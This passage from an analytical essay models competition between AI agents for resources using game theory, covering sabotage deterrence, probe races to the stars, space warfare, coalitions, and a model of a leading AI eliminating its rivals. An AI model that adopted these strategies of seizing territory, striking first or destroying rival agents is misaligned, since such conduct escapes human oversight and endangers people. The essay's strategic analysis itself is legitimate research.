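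Sharing the prize works better. In the original example, if the loser is guaranteed about 45 per cent of the prize, neither player deploys until the prize is large enough to justify the risk to both. With an equal split, neither player gains by going first. An agreed division could therefore prevent the race, provided the winner keeps to it.

### Sabotage between states

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states already deter each other from racing to build AI that far surpasses people. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. A state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Those rivals might start with spying and covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. This threat has an advantage over punishment alone, because successful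 sabotage also removes the gain that made the project attractive. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make the steps of escalation clear, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims, using China and the United States as the example. China must expect an American lead to leave it powerless, it must be willing to attack in response, and the United States must back down. Delaney gives these claims probabilities of 70, 60 and 60 per cent, which together imply about a 25 per cent chance that such threats will delay AI development by at least six months.

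The main weakness is the same one that lets A take a region in small steps. A nuclear attack is obvious, but a state can enlarge its data centres and training runs gradually, never giving its rival a clear moment to intervene. Delaney replies that an unclear line can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets, but it probably sends fewer than it would if it were sure none would be shot down.

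*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on threats of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. AI agents could face the same problem. If B can no longer quietly disable A's launch site, it has to choose between doing nothing and bombing it.

### Guarding many places at once

A region may have many entrances, and B can't guard all of them equally well. Game theorists study this problem with *Colonel Blotto* games, in which each side divides its forces among several battlefields. *Information Structure of Defection Decisions in a Colonel Blotto Model of Deterrence* (Mott, Grimsman and Paarporn, 2026) adds deterrence to a game with two battlefields. Each defender can capture one attacker, and attackers turn back if they think their chance of capture is too high. The risk they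 accept depends on the reward for getting through divided by the penalty for capture. The attacking side wins a battlefield if even one attacker gets through, so the model would suit a region where a single self-replicating probe could start an industry.

Suppose A has 100 probes and B has 40 interceptors. If A sends all its probes to one of two entrances, chosen at random, B catches 20 on average, however it divides its interceptors. If the probes know only the two sides' general plans, B can be sure of deterring them only if a 20 per cent risk of capture is enough to deter them. If getting through is worth 10 per probe, the penalty for capture must therefore be more than 50.

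Mott and colleagues solve only the two-battlefield case, but the same calculation shows why a large region is hard to protect. With ten entrances, B catches an average of four probes, and the penalty must exceed 250. To keep the penalty at 50, B would need five times as many interceptors.

Deterrence also depends on what the attackers know. In the example, B can capture at most 40 per cent of the probes. If the probes turn back at a 30 per cent risk of capture, B should hide how well it guards each entrance, since any probe that finds an unguarded one will go ahead. If they accept a 50 per cent risk, B's total strength won't deter them, and B does better if they can see where it has concentrated its interceptors, because it may at least protect one entrance.

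Sometimes there is no stable outcome. Mott and colleagues consider two attackers against two defenders, where the attackers know only the general plans. The defending side can always deter attackers that will accept only a risk below one half, and the attacking side can ignore deterrence if its troops accept a risk of two thirds or more. Between those values the game has no equilibrium, so whatever the two sides do, at least one would gain by changing its plan. A and B might then keep rearranging their forces instead of settling into a standoff.

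The attackers in this model are troops who may disobey their general to save themselves. An AI agent's probes might have no motive to avoid capture, and losing a cheap machine might matter little to the agent. B would then have to threaten something A values more, such as A's holdings elsewhere.

### Threatening to destroy the region

B could also threaten to make the region useless to everyone. If A has seized all of it, B would lose only the resources it used to carry out the threat. But B would gain nothing either, so A would believe the threat only if B had bound itself in advance to carry it out. The threat is even less believable against a small seizure. If each agent holds 50 units of the region and A takes 10 from B, B would have to give up its remaining 40 to punish A.

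Schelling proposed that when a threat is too large to be believed, an agent can threaten a risk of disaster instead of certain disaster. Taking 10 would raise A's holdings from 50 to 60, but if the seizure carries more than a one in six chance of destroying the whole region, A does better on average by leaving B alone. At a one in six risk, B loses about 7 on average, compared with 40 if destruction is certain. B still has to create a situation that it can't fully control, and both agents may lose everything.

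The disasters at the far end of this scale, such as *vacuum decay*, would destroy much more than one region. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If a small patch dropped to a lower state, a bubble with different physical laws could spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody knows whether this can happen or whether anyone could trigger it.

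Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, contacted 105 researchers and received 20 responses. The respondents' average estimate of the chance that vacuum decay is possible was 45.6 per cent. If it is possible, they put the chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger it at 18.8 per cent on average, but eleven answered zero and five answered 90 per cent or more. Some of the sceptics argued that the extreme conditions of the early universe would already have caused the decay. Those who gave high estimates thought that a sufficiently advanced civilization could do anything that physics allows.

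*Destroying the universe* explains why triggering vacuum decay looks so hard. It estimates that one method would need less than a kilojoule of energy, but an enormous number of Higgs particles would have to converge in an exact pattern that no known technique could produce. Another method would use tiny black holes and might need accelerators the size of a galaxy. The author guesses there is a 25 per cent chance that some advanced civilization could trigger the decay, and considers it very unlikely with only the solar system's resources. This guess and the survey averages are too speculative to build a strategy on.

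Even if vacuum decay were possible, it would make a poor threat. B would destroy itself along with A, and it couldn't demonstrate the weapon beforehand to an agent that doubted the physics. The bubble also wouldn't reach everyone. In the essay's simple model of expansion at the speed of light, galaxies at the frontier survive because a bubble that starts behind them travels no faster than they do. An agent that feared such a weapon might therefore expand faster instead of staying put.

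The greater danger may be that many agents can trigger the decay. If each of 1,000 independent agents had a 1 in 500 chance of doing so, by accident or on purpose, the chance that at least one would do it would be about 86 per cent.

### When threats keep the peace

The figures in this table come from the examples above.

| Condition | Effect on deterrence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The expected penalty exceeds the gain, and answering costs less than giving way | Holds | A expects to lose 101 by gaining 100; B pays 15 to save 100 |
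| A takes small pieces and secures each before taking the next | Erodes | B won't pay 15 to recover 10, ten times over |
| B has a small, cheap response to small seizures | Holds | The response costs A at least 14 and B less than 10 |
| B has more places to guard | Erodes | Going from two entrances to ten raises the necessary penalty from 50 to 250 |
| Both agents have a secure second strike | Holds | A attacks only if it thinks B is more than 83% likely to attack |
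| The agent that strikes first can cripple the other | May provoke attack | The same threshold falls to 33% |
| B's response is automatic | Holds until a false alarm starts a war | A 1% yearly risk becomes 63% over a century |
| Unseen agents may be nearby | Uncertain; knowledge of B alone can't settle whether to strike | Striking a known aggressor is sure to be the better choice only if the chance that they act is below 44.5% |
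| Holding back doesn't avoid the disaster, and the winner takes everything | May provoke a race | Going first loses 10, and going second loses 50 |

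## Who gets an unclaimed region, and can they hold it?

When nobody holds a region and nothing keeps anyone out, each part of it goes to whichever agent gets there first. Suppose A and B launch equally fast probes at the same moment from bases ten light-years apart. A gets every star closer to its own base than to B's, and B gets the rest. On a map, the border is a straight line halfway between the two bases.

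A head start bends that line. If A leaves 20 years early at a tenth of the speed of light, its probes have covered two light-years before B's set out. Every point on the border is then two light-years farther from A's base than from B's, which makes the border a hyperbola that bends around B's base. Directly between the bases, it lies six light-years from A's and four from B's. Farther out, B's territory opens into a wide cone.

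B's share of distant space is (1 − vt/D)/2, where v is the speed of the probes, t is A's head start and D is the distance between the bases. In this case B gets 40 per cent. If A had a head start of 50 years, B would get 25 per cent, and if A had 100 years, its probes would reach B's base before B launched any.

Slower probes hurt an agent more than a late start does, because a late start can still leave it a fixed fraction of all space, while slower probes confine it to a limited region. Suppose A and B launch at the same time, but A's probes travel at 0.12 of the speed of light and B's at 0.10. B gets a star only if the star is more than 1.2 times as far from A's base as from B's. All such stars lie inside a sphere around B's base (a circle on the map) about 55 light-years across, and A gets everything outside it. If A were twice as fast as B, the sphere would be only 13 light-years across.

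### When both start from the same place

Two AI agents built on Earth would share a starting point, and then the only question is how far the early one gets before a faster one passes it. Suppose the leader travels at speed v1, and the follower leaves t years later at a higher speed v2. The leader reaches distance r after r/v1 years and the follower after t + r/v2. These times are equal at

r = t·v1·v2/(v2 − v1).

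If the leader travels at 0.10 of the speed of light and the follower leaves ten years later at 0.12, the follower catches up at 10 × 0.012/0.02 = 6 light-years. The leader gets Alpha Centauri and reaches Barnard's Star about three weeks before the follower, which gets everything farther away.

Over very long distances, a head start gives almost no advantage. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, worked out when a civilization should wait for better probes instead of launching now. For a trip of a billion light-years at close to the speed of light, a speed gain of one part in a billion justifies waiting a year. He concludes that rational competitors might all hold back until their technology stops improving.

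At that point the agent with more resources wins. Sandberg assumes that both sides can turn matter into energy without loss, so an agent that makes a fraction f of its matter into probes and burns the rest can launch them at √(1 − f²) of the speed of light. Suppose B has 100 units of matter, A has 200, and a probe takes one unit. If B builds 80 probes, they travel at 0.6 of the speed of light. A can also build 80, burn the other 120 units, and send its probes to the same stars at 0.92.

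B's best reply is to send fewer, faster probes. If it builds only 20, they travel at 0.98 of the speed of light and beat A's to 20 stars. But if A finds out which stars B is targeting, it can use a little over 100 units to get there first and still send 60 probes elsewhere at nearly 0.8 of the speed of light. B's plan therefore depends on secrecy, and Sandberg expects the weaker side to pick targets at random or launch early and stealthily. Speed is also limited because dust and gas would destroy a probe that went too fast. Once both sides reach that limit, A's extra resources no longer make its probes faster. Launching might then be a gamble on whose probe breaks down, and agents may send probes that will probably fail.

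All these borders come from treating the race as a single launch, but in practice each captured star becomes a new base. Sandberg finds that an effective strategy is to take nearby resources slowly and then use them to launch fast probes at distant targets. In the earlier example, the leader might overtake the follower again by using Alpha Centauri as a base, if it could build up industry there quickly enough.

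### A race between two AI systems

An analysis posted online in 2026 applies this kind of reasoning to two rival AI systems, one with fewer robots but a head start of some days. It assumes that the head start more than makes up for having fewer robots, that the two do not fight on Earth, and that each can double its industry in less than a year, perhaps in days. Both then have to decide when to stop building and launch.

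Its starting point is Project Daedalus, a design study from the 1970s for an interstellar ship of 54,000 tonnes with a payload of 500 tonnes. Daedalus would have reached 12 per cent of the speed of light with no means of stopping. If it had to keep half of that capacity for braking, it could cruise at only 6 per cent. A rocket's top speed grows with the logarithm of the ratio between its launch mass and its payload, so each doubling of the ship adds the same small amount of speed. This table extends the Daedalus figures to larger ships that brake at Alpha Centauri:

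| Launch mass per tonne of payload | Cruising speed | Length of the trip | Time saved by doubling the launch mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 tonnes (Daedalus) | 6% of light speed | 73 years | 9 years |
| 10,000 tonnes | 12% | 37 years | 2.6 years |
| 100 million tonnes | 24% | 18.5 years | 8 months |
| 1 trillion tonnes | 35% | 12 years | Under 4 months |

An agent whose industry doubles every year should not launch a Daedalus, because waiting a year for a ship twice the size gets it there about eight years sooner. It should keep building until another doubling would take longer than the time it would save. If A always has twice B's industry and both launch together, the last column also gives A's lead on arrival.

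Luck at the destination probably won't reverse that lead. The analysis allows a probe at most 3,000 hours, or about four months, to find its first usable ore once it reaches a planet. A's lead is longer than that in every row of the table except the last, where a probe that found ore at once could overtake a rival that had arrived first. So the weaker agent generally loses any race to a star that both are aiming for.

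B might still win a star that A isn't aiming for. If A sees B's fleet leave and works out where it is going, A can send a faster one to the same place. If A can't tell, B may arrive alone, build an industry there and launch again. In the analysis's example, B takes Wolf 359 while A takes other nearby stars, including Lalande 21185. B is then well placed to take Ross 128, which is about four light-years from Wolf 359 but nearly seven from Lalande 21185 and eleven from the Sun.

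It is hard to say how much of the galaxy B could get this way, and the author doesn't try to estimate it. As a rough guide, at equal speeds B's territory can widen without limit only if its star is on the outer edge of the stars the two agents have settled. If A holds stars on every side, B gets a closed pocket. B should therefore head for the edge, and A should try to get bases beyond it.

The particular numbers in this table don't deserve much weight, because they come from scaling up one paper design by a factor of up to ten billion. At 100 million tonnes of ship per tonne of payload, the design's 500-tonne payload would need a ship of 50 billion tonnes, and the author concedes that a self-replicating payload may need to be far heavier than that. The table also assumes that ships carry all their own fuel. The fuel ratios would be quite different if an agent could push its probes with lasers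 from home or brake them against the thin gas between the stars. It seems more reliable that fast-growing agents gain more by building than by leaving early, until their ships are very large.

### Burning the prize to reach it

An agent that uses more resources to travel faster has fewer left when it arrives. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) argues that racing for territory could use up much of the resources at stake. In its model, "seeds" fly between "oases" such as stars, grow a colony where they land, and send out more seeds. Whoever lands first owns the oasis, and nobody can enforce a claim to an empty one.

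Suppose one line of colonists launches 1,000 seeds from each oasis at moderate speed, and 500 survive to found new colonies. Another line puts so much of its resources into speed that it can launch only 100 seeds, of which one survives. The fast line never grows in number at the frontier, but it doesn't die out, and it stays ahead, so after enough generations it is the only line there. Hanson finds that, in general, at a stable leading edge, on average only one of the seeds launched from an oasis survives to colonize another. In this example the other 99 are lost, along with the resources used to launch them.

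Selection can produce this outcome even if no colonist wants it, provided that the colonists' values vary or can change, colonies decide for themselves, and the process runs for long enough. Sandberg points out that the last condition may fail. Hanson's colonists make many short hops, so selection acts over many generations. A civilization that sent probes directly to distant galaxies would go through only a few generations and might use modest resources.

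Even without selection, two rivals can waste a lot of energy trying to arrive first. On a trip of 1,000 light-years, going from 90 to 99 per cent of the speed of light requires almost five times the energy and saves about 100 years. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent multiplies the energy by another three and a half and saves nine years. Those nine years matter if a rival would otherwise arrive five years earlier, but they hardly matter otherwise to an agent that will hold a star for billions of years.

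Secure ownership makes this worse because the race then decides who keeps the star for good. Suppose a star is worth 100, and the two agents' chances of arriving first depend on their spending on speed in the same way that their chances of victory depended on arms in Tullock's formula. If whoever arrives first is certain to keep the star, each agent spends 25, and together they use up half the star's value before either arrives. If the loser of the race had a 25 per cent chance of taking the star later, arriving first would be worth only 50 more than arriving second, and each would spend 12.5 on the race. They would also spend resources on the later fight. A strong defence can therefore shift waste from fighting to racing without eliminating it.

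The agents would do better to divide the stars before they launch. Racing is their disagreement point, as fighting was in the earlier examples. If A would win 60 per cent of a region worth 100 and B 40 per cent, and each would spend 20 on speed, racing is worth 40 to A and 20 to B. Any division that gives A between 40 and 80 would leave both better off than racing.

The hard part is keeping to the division, as Hanson argued in an email discussion of his paper. Property rights would slow colonization, and if some colonists slipped ahead of the agreed pace, the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. An agreement would therefore need either a way to stop violations at launch or monitors that travel on the probes.

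### Driving out an owner

All of this assumes that whoever reaches a region first keeps it. Sandberg treats claimed resources as safe because an owner could burn them rather than let an invader have them, but the previous section raised doubts about threats of total destruction. A better reason would be that an attacker must use more resources to take a region than its holder must use to keep it. The comparison between these two amounts is called the *offence-defence balance*.

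*Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (Millidge, 2025) makes the most detailed case that owners have the advantage over attackers, though Millidge says he isn't a physicist and could easily be wrong about specifics. He imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light-years apart. Each is run by a civilization that uses the energy of its whole galaxy and has reached the limits of technology. The attacker has three kinds of weapon.

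Swarms of solar collectors around many stars could power lasers aimed at a single spot in the other galaxy. The beam would arrive without warning, since nothing travels faster than light. Almost nothing between the galaxies would absorb it. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. The attacker can predict where stars and planets will be by then, but a habitat that has changed course at random even once or twice could be almost anywhere.

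**Fast projectiles.** A lump of matter at 90 per cent of the speed of light needs no explosives, and unlike a beam it can look for its target on the way and steer. But light from the launch arrives before the projectile does, so defenders who saw the launch would have more than 250,000 years to prepare. Even those who noticed the projectile only at the edge of their galaxy would usually have years. They can make it miss without destroying it, by using a laser to blind its sensors and boil off some of its surface, which pushes it slightly off course. It will then most likely fly on through empty space. The attacker can respond with decoys, stealth and enormous numbers of projectiles, so this contest is closer than the one between beams and moving habitats.

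**Invasion fleets.** Invading ships have to stop at their target. According to Sandberg's formulas, braking from 87 per cent of the speed of light takes even a perfect rocket 3.7 tonnes at the start of braking for each tonne that arrives, and a fusion rocket about 64,000. The exhaust also points straight at the defenders, possibly for thousands of years. Any ships that survive then face an enemy with all its industry nearby. Millidge thinks invasion makes sense only late in a war, with small self-replicating probes that settle in the wreckage.

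The attacker wouldn't see the results of its first salvo until 2.5 million years after it landed, and until then would have to keep firing without knowing whether the attack was working. Millidge concludes that conquering a prepared galaxy would take more resources than the galaxy is worth. That makes the attacker's fighting value negative, so it can't credibly threaten a war of conquest to get a better share.

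### Do his figures hold up?

Millidge writes of focusing a laser on a target a few hundred kilometres across with an aperture "thousands of kilometers across", which is more than ten thousand times too small. Any beam spreads as it travels, and the width of the spot is roughly the wavelength times the distance divided by the width of the aperture. Focusing light with a wavelength of one micrometre on a 300-kilometre spot in Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away, takes an aperture about 10^11 metres wide, or roughly half the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Telescopes obey the same limit, and Millidge gets it right for them. He says that seeing one-kilometre details in Andromeda takes an array 100 times as wide as the Earth's distance from the Sun.

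He also says that 10^35 watts would vaporize the Earth in ten microseconds. He puts the energy needed at 10^32 joules, which would take a millisecond to deliver at that power. (Ten microseconds would be right for 10^37 watts, which is about the total output of the Milky Way's stars.)

Planets remain vulnerable even after both errors are corrected. A beam of 10^35 watts sent through an aperture of only 5,000 kilometres would spread to a spot millions of kilometres wide and waste nearly all its energy, but it would still destroy the Earth within minutes. With the correct aperture, a single star like the Sun could power a beam that destroyed the Earth in about three days. The main conclusion also still holds, because wider beams and the need for larger apertures make an attack harder.

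An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, raises nine objections to the essay but concludes that its main claim probably survives them. The critique catches the aperture mistake but overcorrects, because its figure of 10^14 to 10^15 metres would produce a spot a few hundred metres wide or less. Its objection about black holes is stronger. Millidge suggests that defenders could shelter behind one, but a black hole's gravity bends light around it and concentrates that light on the far side.

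Another objection in the critique is that deflecting a projectile takes a lot of energy. Pushing a million-tonne projectile 100 kilometres off course in 4,000 seconds means changing its speed by 25 metres per second, which would take around 10^20 joules by the critique's estimate. That is a great deal by present standards, but the attacker needed about 10^26 joules to get the same projectile up to 90 per cent of the speed of light. On the critique's own figures, then, the defender uses about a millionth as much energy as the attacker. This ratio is probably the best single number in favour of Millidge's view, though it doesn't include the resources needed to watch the sky and station lasers in the right places.

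### Who can still lose a region

Millidge also notes two exceptions. An attacker that hates its neighbour, or objects to how the neighbour uses its resources, may accept losing more than it gains. And a young civilization that keeps everything it has around fixed stars could lose nearly all of it in the first strike, because anything on a predictable orbit, including the Earth, is an easy target even from millions of light-years away.

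Being prepared also takes a lot of resources. Millidge's ideal defender takes its stars apart for fuel and spreads itself over billions of habitats that change course every few thousand years. Spreading out is a particular problem for an AI agent, because a mind needs its hardware close together to think fast. If its parts are a light-hour apart, a question and its answer take two hours. The agent therefore has to give up some speed of thought to become harder to hit. In an online discussion of the subject, a participant who put about 80 per cent on defence having the advantage admitted that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets because they can't dodge quickly enough. If so, holding a region safely may mean giving up a good part of its value.

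The argument depends heavily on the assumption that both sides are equally strong, a point also made in the critique. Suppose an attacker must spend ten units of resources for every unit the defender spends. That would stop an attacker only as strong as the defender, but one with 100 times the defender's resources could easily spend that much and may only care whether the region is worth it. Agents that began expanding at different times could well differ by that much.

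Millidge also rules out faster-than-light travel and other departures from known physical limits, and says his conclusions can't be relied on if any of them is possible. That is reasonable, but it means judging weapons developed over millions of years by what people knew in 2025. He also leaves out espionage and manipulation, and expects cyberattacks to favour the defender in the long run because cryptography does. These threats are more dangerous to an agent made of software than to a state. Distance would do little to protect the agent if its copies shared a software flaw, since a message exploiting the flaw could be sent in every direction at once at the speed of light.

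Finally, an owner who is safe from conquest may still be open to attack. Gwern takes nearly the opposite view to Millidge, claiming in *Colder Wars* that mutual deterrence won't work in space and that pre-emptive strikes are all but guaranteed. Millidge partly agrees. He accepts that a surprise strike on fixed targets would be devastating, but denies that the attacker would gain from it if the defender had prepared.

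### The answer depends on distance

Millidge chose two neighbouring galaxies as one of the best cases for an attacker, on the grounds that longer distances are worse for it. Shorter distances are better for it, as this table shows:

| Distance between attacker and target | Age of the aiming information when a beam arrives | How far a habitat drifts in that time after changing its speed by 1 metre per second | Warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed, seen at launch |
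|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | 160 billion km | 280,000 years |
| 10 light-years | 20 years | 630,000 km | 13 months |
| 1 light-hour | 2 hours | 7 km | 7 minutes |

At ten light-years, an attacker whose beam covers a radius of 300 kilometres would need more than four million shots to search the area where the habitat might be, but at one light-hour it would need only one. Millidge accepts that attackers and defenders would be much more evenly matched between neighbouring stars or inside a divided galaxy, though he still gives defenders a small edge. Based on the last row, I doubt they would have even that edge within one planetary system, at least for anything large and slow.

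Sandberg reached a similar view in the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*. He thinks the likelihood of war rises and falls as distances grow. Earth orbit is dangerous because everything is close together and moving fast. Mars is much safer at present, since a missile takes months to arrive and its target can move. Better spacecraft could make a whole solar system easy to reach, and he thinks several rivals would then find it hard to share one. Distance may protect agents again at the scale of a galaxy, though he calls this very unclear. At the largest scale, the expansion of the universe separates the parties so completely that they can't even tell their own side that a war has begun.

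At the near end of the scale, people disagree about whether orbit favours attackers or defenders. An article in Inkstick argues that the advantage is shifting towards defence, because an attacker now faces constellations of thousands of satellites instead of a few large ones. This is Millidge's dispersal on a small scale. Others think orbit favours attackers, because defenders have nowhere to hide and no ground to fortify. Nautilus reports the astrobiologist Charles Cockell's argument that fragile habitats could keep the peace between planets through mutually assured destruction. AI agents might be somewhat less fragile, because computers don't need to breathe.

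Agents that start on Earth would have to pass through the dangerous distances before they reached the safe ones. An agent that expects to lose the race to the stars, and knows it can't win them back later, may do better by fighting first. Suppose A and B are racing for a region worth 100, and B expects to get only 10 per cent of it. If B instead fought A on Earth, it would have a 40 per cent chance of winning the whole region, but would lose 10 in the fight whether or not it won. Fighting is then worth 30 to B, while racing is worth 10. The easier it will be for A to defend the stars it claims, the less B can expect to gain by waiting.

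This is the commitment problem again, so a promise of a larger share later won't reassure B. A would have to hand over something before anyone leaves. If A gave B enough launch capacity to reach 30 per cent of the region first, B could take its share without A's help and defend it in the same way that A defends its own stars.

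## What changes when there are three or more agents?

A deal between two agents has to satisfy both, but when there are three, any two can make a deal at the expense of the third. Suppose A, B and C share a region worth 100, any two of them can overpower the third, and fighting destroys nothing. If each holds a third, A can offer B an even split of the whole region, which leaves C with nothing. C can then offer B 60 and keep 40, which leaves A with nothing. A can then offer C 50 and keep 50, and so on without end.

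No division stops the bidding. Any two of the three agents could take all 100 by joining forces, so a division is safe only if every pair already holds 100 between them. The three pairs would then hold 300 in total, which counts each agent's share twice, so the shares would have to add up to 150, but there is only 100 to divide. Game theorists call the set of divisions that no group can improve on the *core*, and here it is empty.

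Losses from fighting can make a division safe again, but only if they are large. When three agents hold equal shares, each pair already has two-thirds of the region, so no pair gains by attacking the third agent if a war would destroy at least a third of the region. With two agents, some division is better for both than fighting, however small the losses are. But if three agents share a group of stars and a war would wreck only a few machines, then under any division some pair would gain by attacking the third.

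### How a threatened agent can survive

The endless bidding assumes that agents care only about how much they get. *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) assumes that leaders also want their countries to survive. An agent that wants to survive has to think about what its ally will do after they win. If B helps A take C's share and A comes out stronger than B, A can take B's share next.

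Ordeshook, Niou and Rose developed this theory in a 1989 book. They call a system stable if no state risks losing its sovereignty. Under a stricter condition, resource stability, only differences in economic growth can change each state's resources.

Suppose A has 40 units of resources, B has 35 and C has 25, and an agent's strength equals its resources. An agent or group with more than half of the total can defeat the rest and take their resources, while two sides with 50 each are deadlocked. A and B could destroy C and finish with 50 each. Neither would let the other take more than that, because an agent with more than 50 could then defeat the other.

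C can prevent this by giving 10 units to A. A then has 50, B has 35 and C has 15. A has gained as much as it would have from the attack, and it is safe because B and C together have only 50. Neither B nor C will help A gain more, because with even one extra unit A could defeat them both. A has no reason to help B attack C if B would have to get everything they took. C could have saved itself by bringing B up to 50 instead, but that would have meant giving up 15 units.

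Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, notes that such a gift works only if the other attacker, here B, can't respond before it is complete. B could tell C to keep its 10 units and join an attack on A, which they would win with 60 units to A's 40. If B then took 15 units from A, B would have 50 and C would still have 25, which C prefers to the 15 it would have after the gift. How quickly C can make the gift depends on what it is giving. An AI agent might hand over control of a data centre in seconds, but a power plant's output is of little use to A until A has machines connected to it.

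In Wagner's own model, which has no gifts, a victim of two attackers resists only one of them. The unopposed attacker absorbs the victim's resources until the other attacker has to change sides to stop it from getting more than half of all resources. How much the victim has left depends on how quickly an unopposed attacker can absorb resources compared with how long it takes to redirect forces. Wagner found that systems of two to five states can be stable even when one state's gain is always another's loss, and that in one well-defined sense three is the most stable number. He also found that the more stable peaceful distributions are unequal, like the 50, 35 and 15 above.

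### What upsets the balance

The example assumes that everyone knows everyone's strength exactly, that the larger side always wins, that victory destroys nothing, and that the total never changes. It also assumes that B, with 35, can't attack C, with 15, because defeating anyone takes more than half of the total. This amounts to assuming that A would defend C, but A would still have its 50 if B took everything C owned, so it is not obvious why A would do so.

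Unequal growth is a more serious problem. Suppose that after C's gift, A's resources grow by 10 per cent a year and B's and C's by 5 per cent. A year later A has 55 and the others have 52.5 between them, so A can defeat them both, and the gift has protected C for only a year. If A grew more slowly than the other two, they could defeat A instead. An agent in C's position should therefore consider growth rates as well as the size of the gift, and it might do better to give 15 to a slow-growing B than 10 to a fast-growing A. The 1989 book adds growth, preventive war, the losses caused by war and geography to the theory for reasons like these.

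Destruction can protect the weakest agent or endanger it. If A and B would lose 13 units each by attacking C, they would lose 26 to gain 25 between them, so C is safe without giving anything away. But suppose C has already made its gift, and then B and C get into a skirmish that destroys 5 units on each side. A now has 50 of the remaining 90 units and can take everything. Once one agent holds half, the others can't safely fight each other, because any losses they suffer give that agent a majority.

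The assumption that survival comes first may not hold for AI agents either. An agent with backups elsewhere might treat defeat in one region as an ordinary loss, so it would have less reason to worry about making an ally too strong.

### Who pays to stop an expander?

Suppose A seizes an empty region and becomes more dangerous to B, C and D. Driving A out is worth 10 units of resources to each of them and would use up 15. Together they would gain 30 by using 15, but an agent that acts alone would use 15 to gain 10, so it does nothing. Economists call something a *public good* if people benefit from it whether or not they helped to provide it. Driving A out is a public good for B, C and D, and each would rather leave it to the other two.

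The problem remains even when a single agent would find it worthwhile to punish A alone. Suppose any one agent could drive A out at a loss of 6 to itself. Each would do so if it were sure that nobody else would, but would rather another agent did it. In the equilibrium where they all behave alike, each acts with a probability that makes the others indifferent between acting and waiting, which requires a 60 per cent chance that nobody else acts. A then gets away with the seizure 36 per cent of the time when two agents could respond, 46 per cent with three and 57 per cent with ten, so punishment becomes less likely as the number of potential punishers grows.

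If one agent has much more at stake than the rest, it may act alone. Suppose A seizes a region bordering B's home, and undoing the seizure is worth 20 to B. B will then spend the full 15 itself. A can respond by choosing seizures that harm each of the others only a little.

Agents could also make conditional promises. If B, C and D each promise to contribute 5 provided the other two do the same, then one refusal ends the plan, so each does better by contributing 5 and gaining 10 than by refusing. But they would first have to agree on how much each contributes, and B might bind itself to contributing only 2.

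Another way to get an agent to punish A is to let it keep what it takes from A. Punishing A then becomes a private good rather than a public one, but it also makes the punisher the next agent to expand.

### When allies gain by sharing forces

Agents that face a common enemy may help each other even if neither cares what happens to the other. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) describes research on a *Coalitional Blotto* game, in which two players each defend their own sites against the same opponent. One of these players may publicly give forces to the other. The opponent then divides its forces between the two players, and they fight. The larger force at each site wins the whole site.

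The game uses a simplified version of Colonel Blotto in which a player's forces only have to match its budget on average. If a side with forces x faces a stronger side with forces y, it wins x/(2y) of the total value on average. With ten or more sites, this is close to the result in the ordinary game.

Suppose B has 40 units of force and C has 10, and each defends a region worth 100. A has 30 units and attacks both. C's region is the easier target, so A sends 20 units there and 10 against B. If B first gives 8 of its units to C, A sends 24 against C and only 6 against B. Both allies then keep more of their regions:

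| A's total force | Does B give 8 units to C? | A sends against B | A sends against C | B keeps | C keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | No | 10 | 20 | 87.5 | 25 |
| 30 | Yes | 6 | 24 | 90.6 | 37.5 |
| 55 | No | 35 | 20 | 56.3 | 25 |
| 55 | Yes | 31 | 24 | 51.6 | 37.5 |

B gains in the upper half of the table because its gift makes it worthwhile for A to put more effort into C's region. The same gift hurts B when A has 55 units. A again moves 4 units from B's region to C's, but it keeps 31 units against B, which the gift has weakened. With a gift of 8, B gains if A has between 20 and 40 units and loses if A has more. So B has a selfish reason to help C against a moderately strong attacker, but not against a very strong one, when C probably needs the help more.

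Paarporn and Marden also report that an ally never gains by throwing away some of its forces, but that it can gain by surrendering territory. Suppose allies B and C have 40 units of force each, and their opponent A has 30. B's region is worth 110 and C's is worth 100. A sends everything against B, who keeps about 69. If B first gives A territory worth 11, its remaining region is worth 99, so A sends everything against C instead and B keeps all 99. C's share falls from 100 to 62.5.

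B gains by appeasing A at the expense of its ally, C. C could respond by giving up territory worth 2, which would make B the better target again. B and C might keep outbidding each other, to A's benefit, unless they had agreed beforehand to make no separate concessions.

### Will there still be several agents?

In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one AI agent would eliminate the rest before a balance of power could form. In their simplest model, the first agent to become powerful prepares an attack on the next one, which prepares a defence. The leader wins if

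attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the follower is behind. The time an agent takes to become powerful in the first place drops out, because the model assumes that it is the same for both.

If the follower is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to build its defence, it is safe on day 18, so an attack that takes 30 days comes too late. Allowing for a few days' uncertainty in these figures, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the leader's chance of winning at about 0.3 per cent. If the lag is 60 days and the attack takes 6 days, the leader is almost certain to win. They tentatively expect both the lag and the defence time to be longer than the attack time, and either one alone would be enough for the leader to win this race.

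The followers' prospects improve as their number grows, because the leader has to divide its efforts and must beat every one of them to be left alone. If it had a 92 per cent chance against each, it would have a 66 per cent chance of beating all of five followers and a 43 per cent chance of beating all of ten. This assumes the attacks are independent, which they wouldn't be if all ten followers shared a software flaw.

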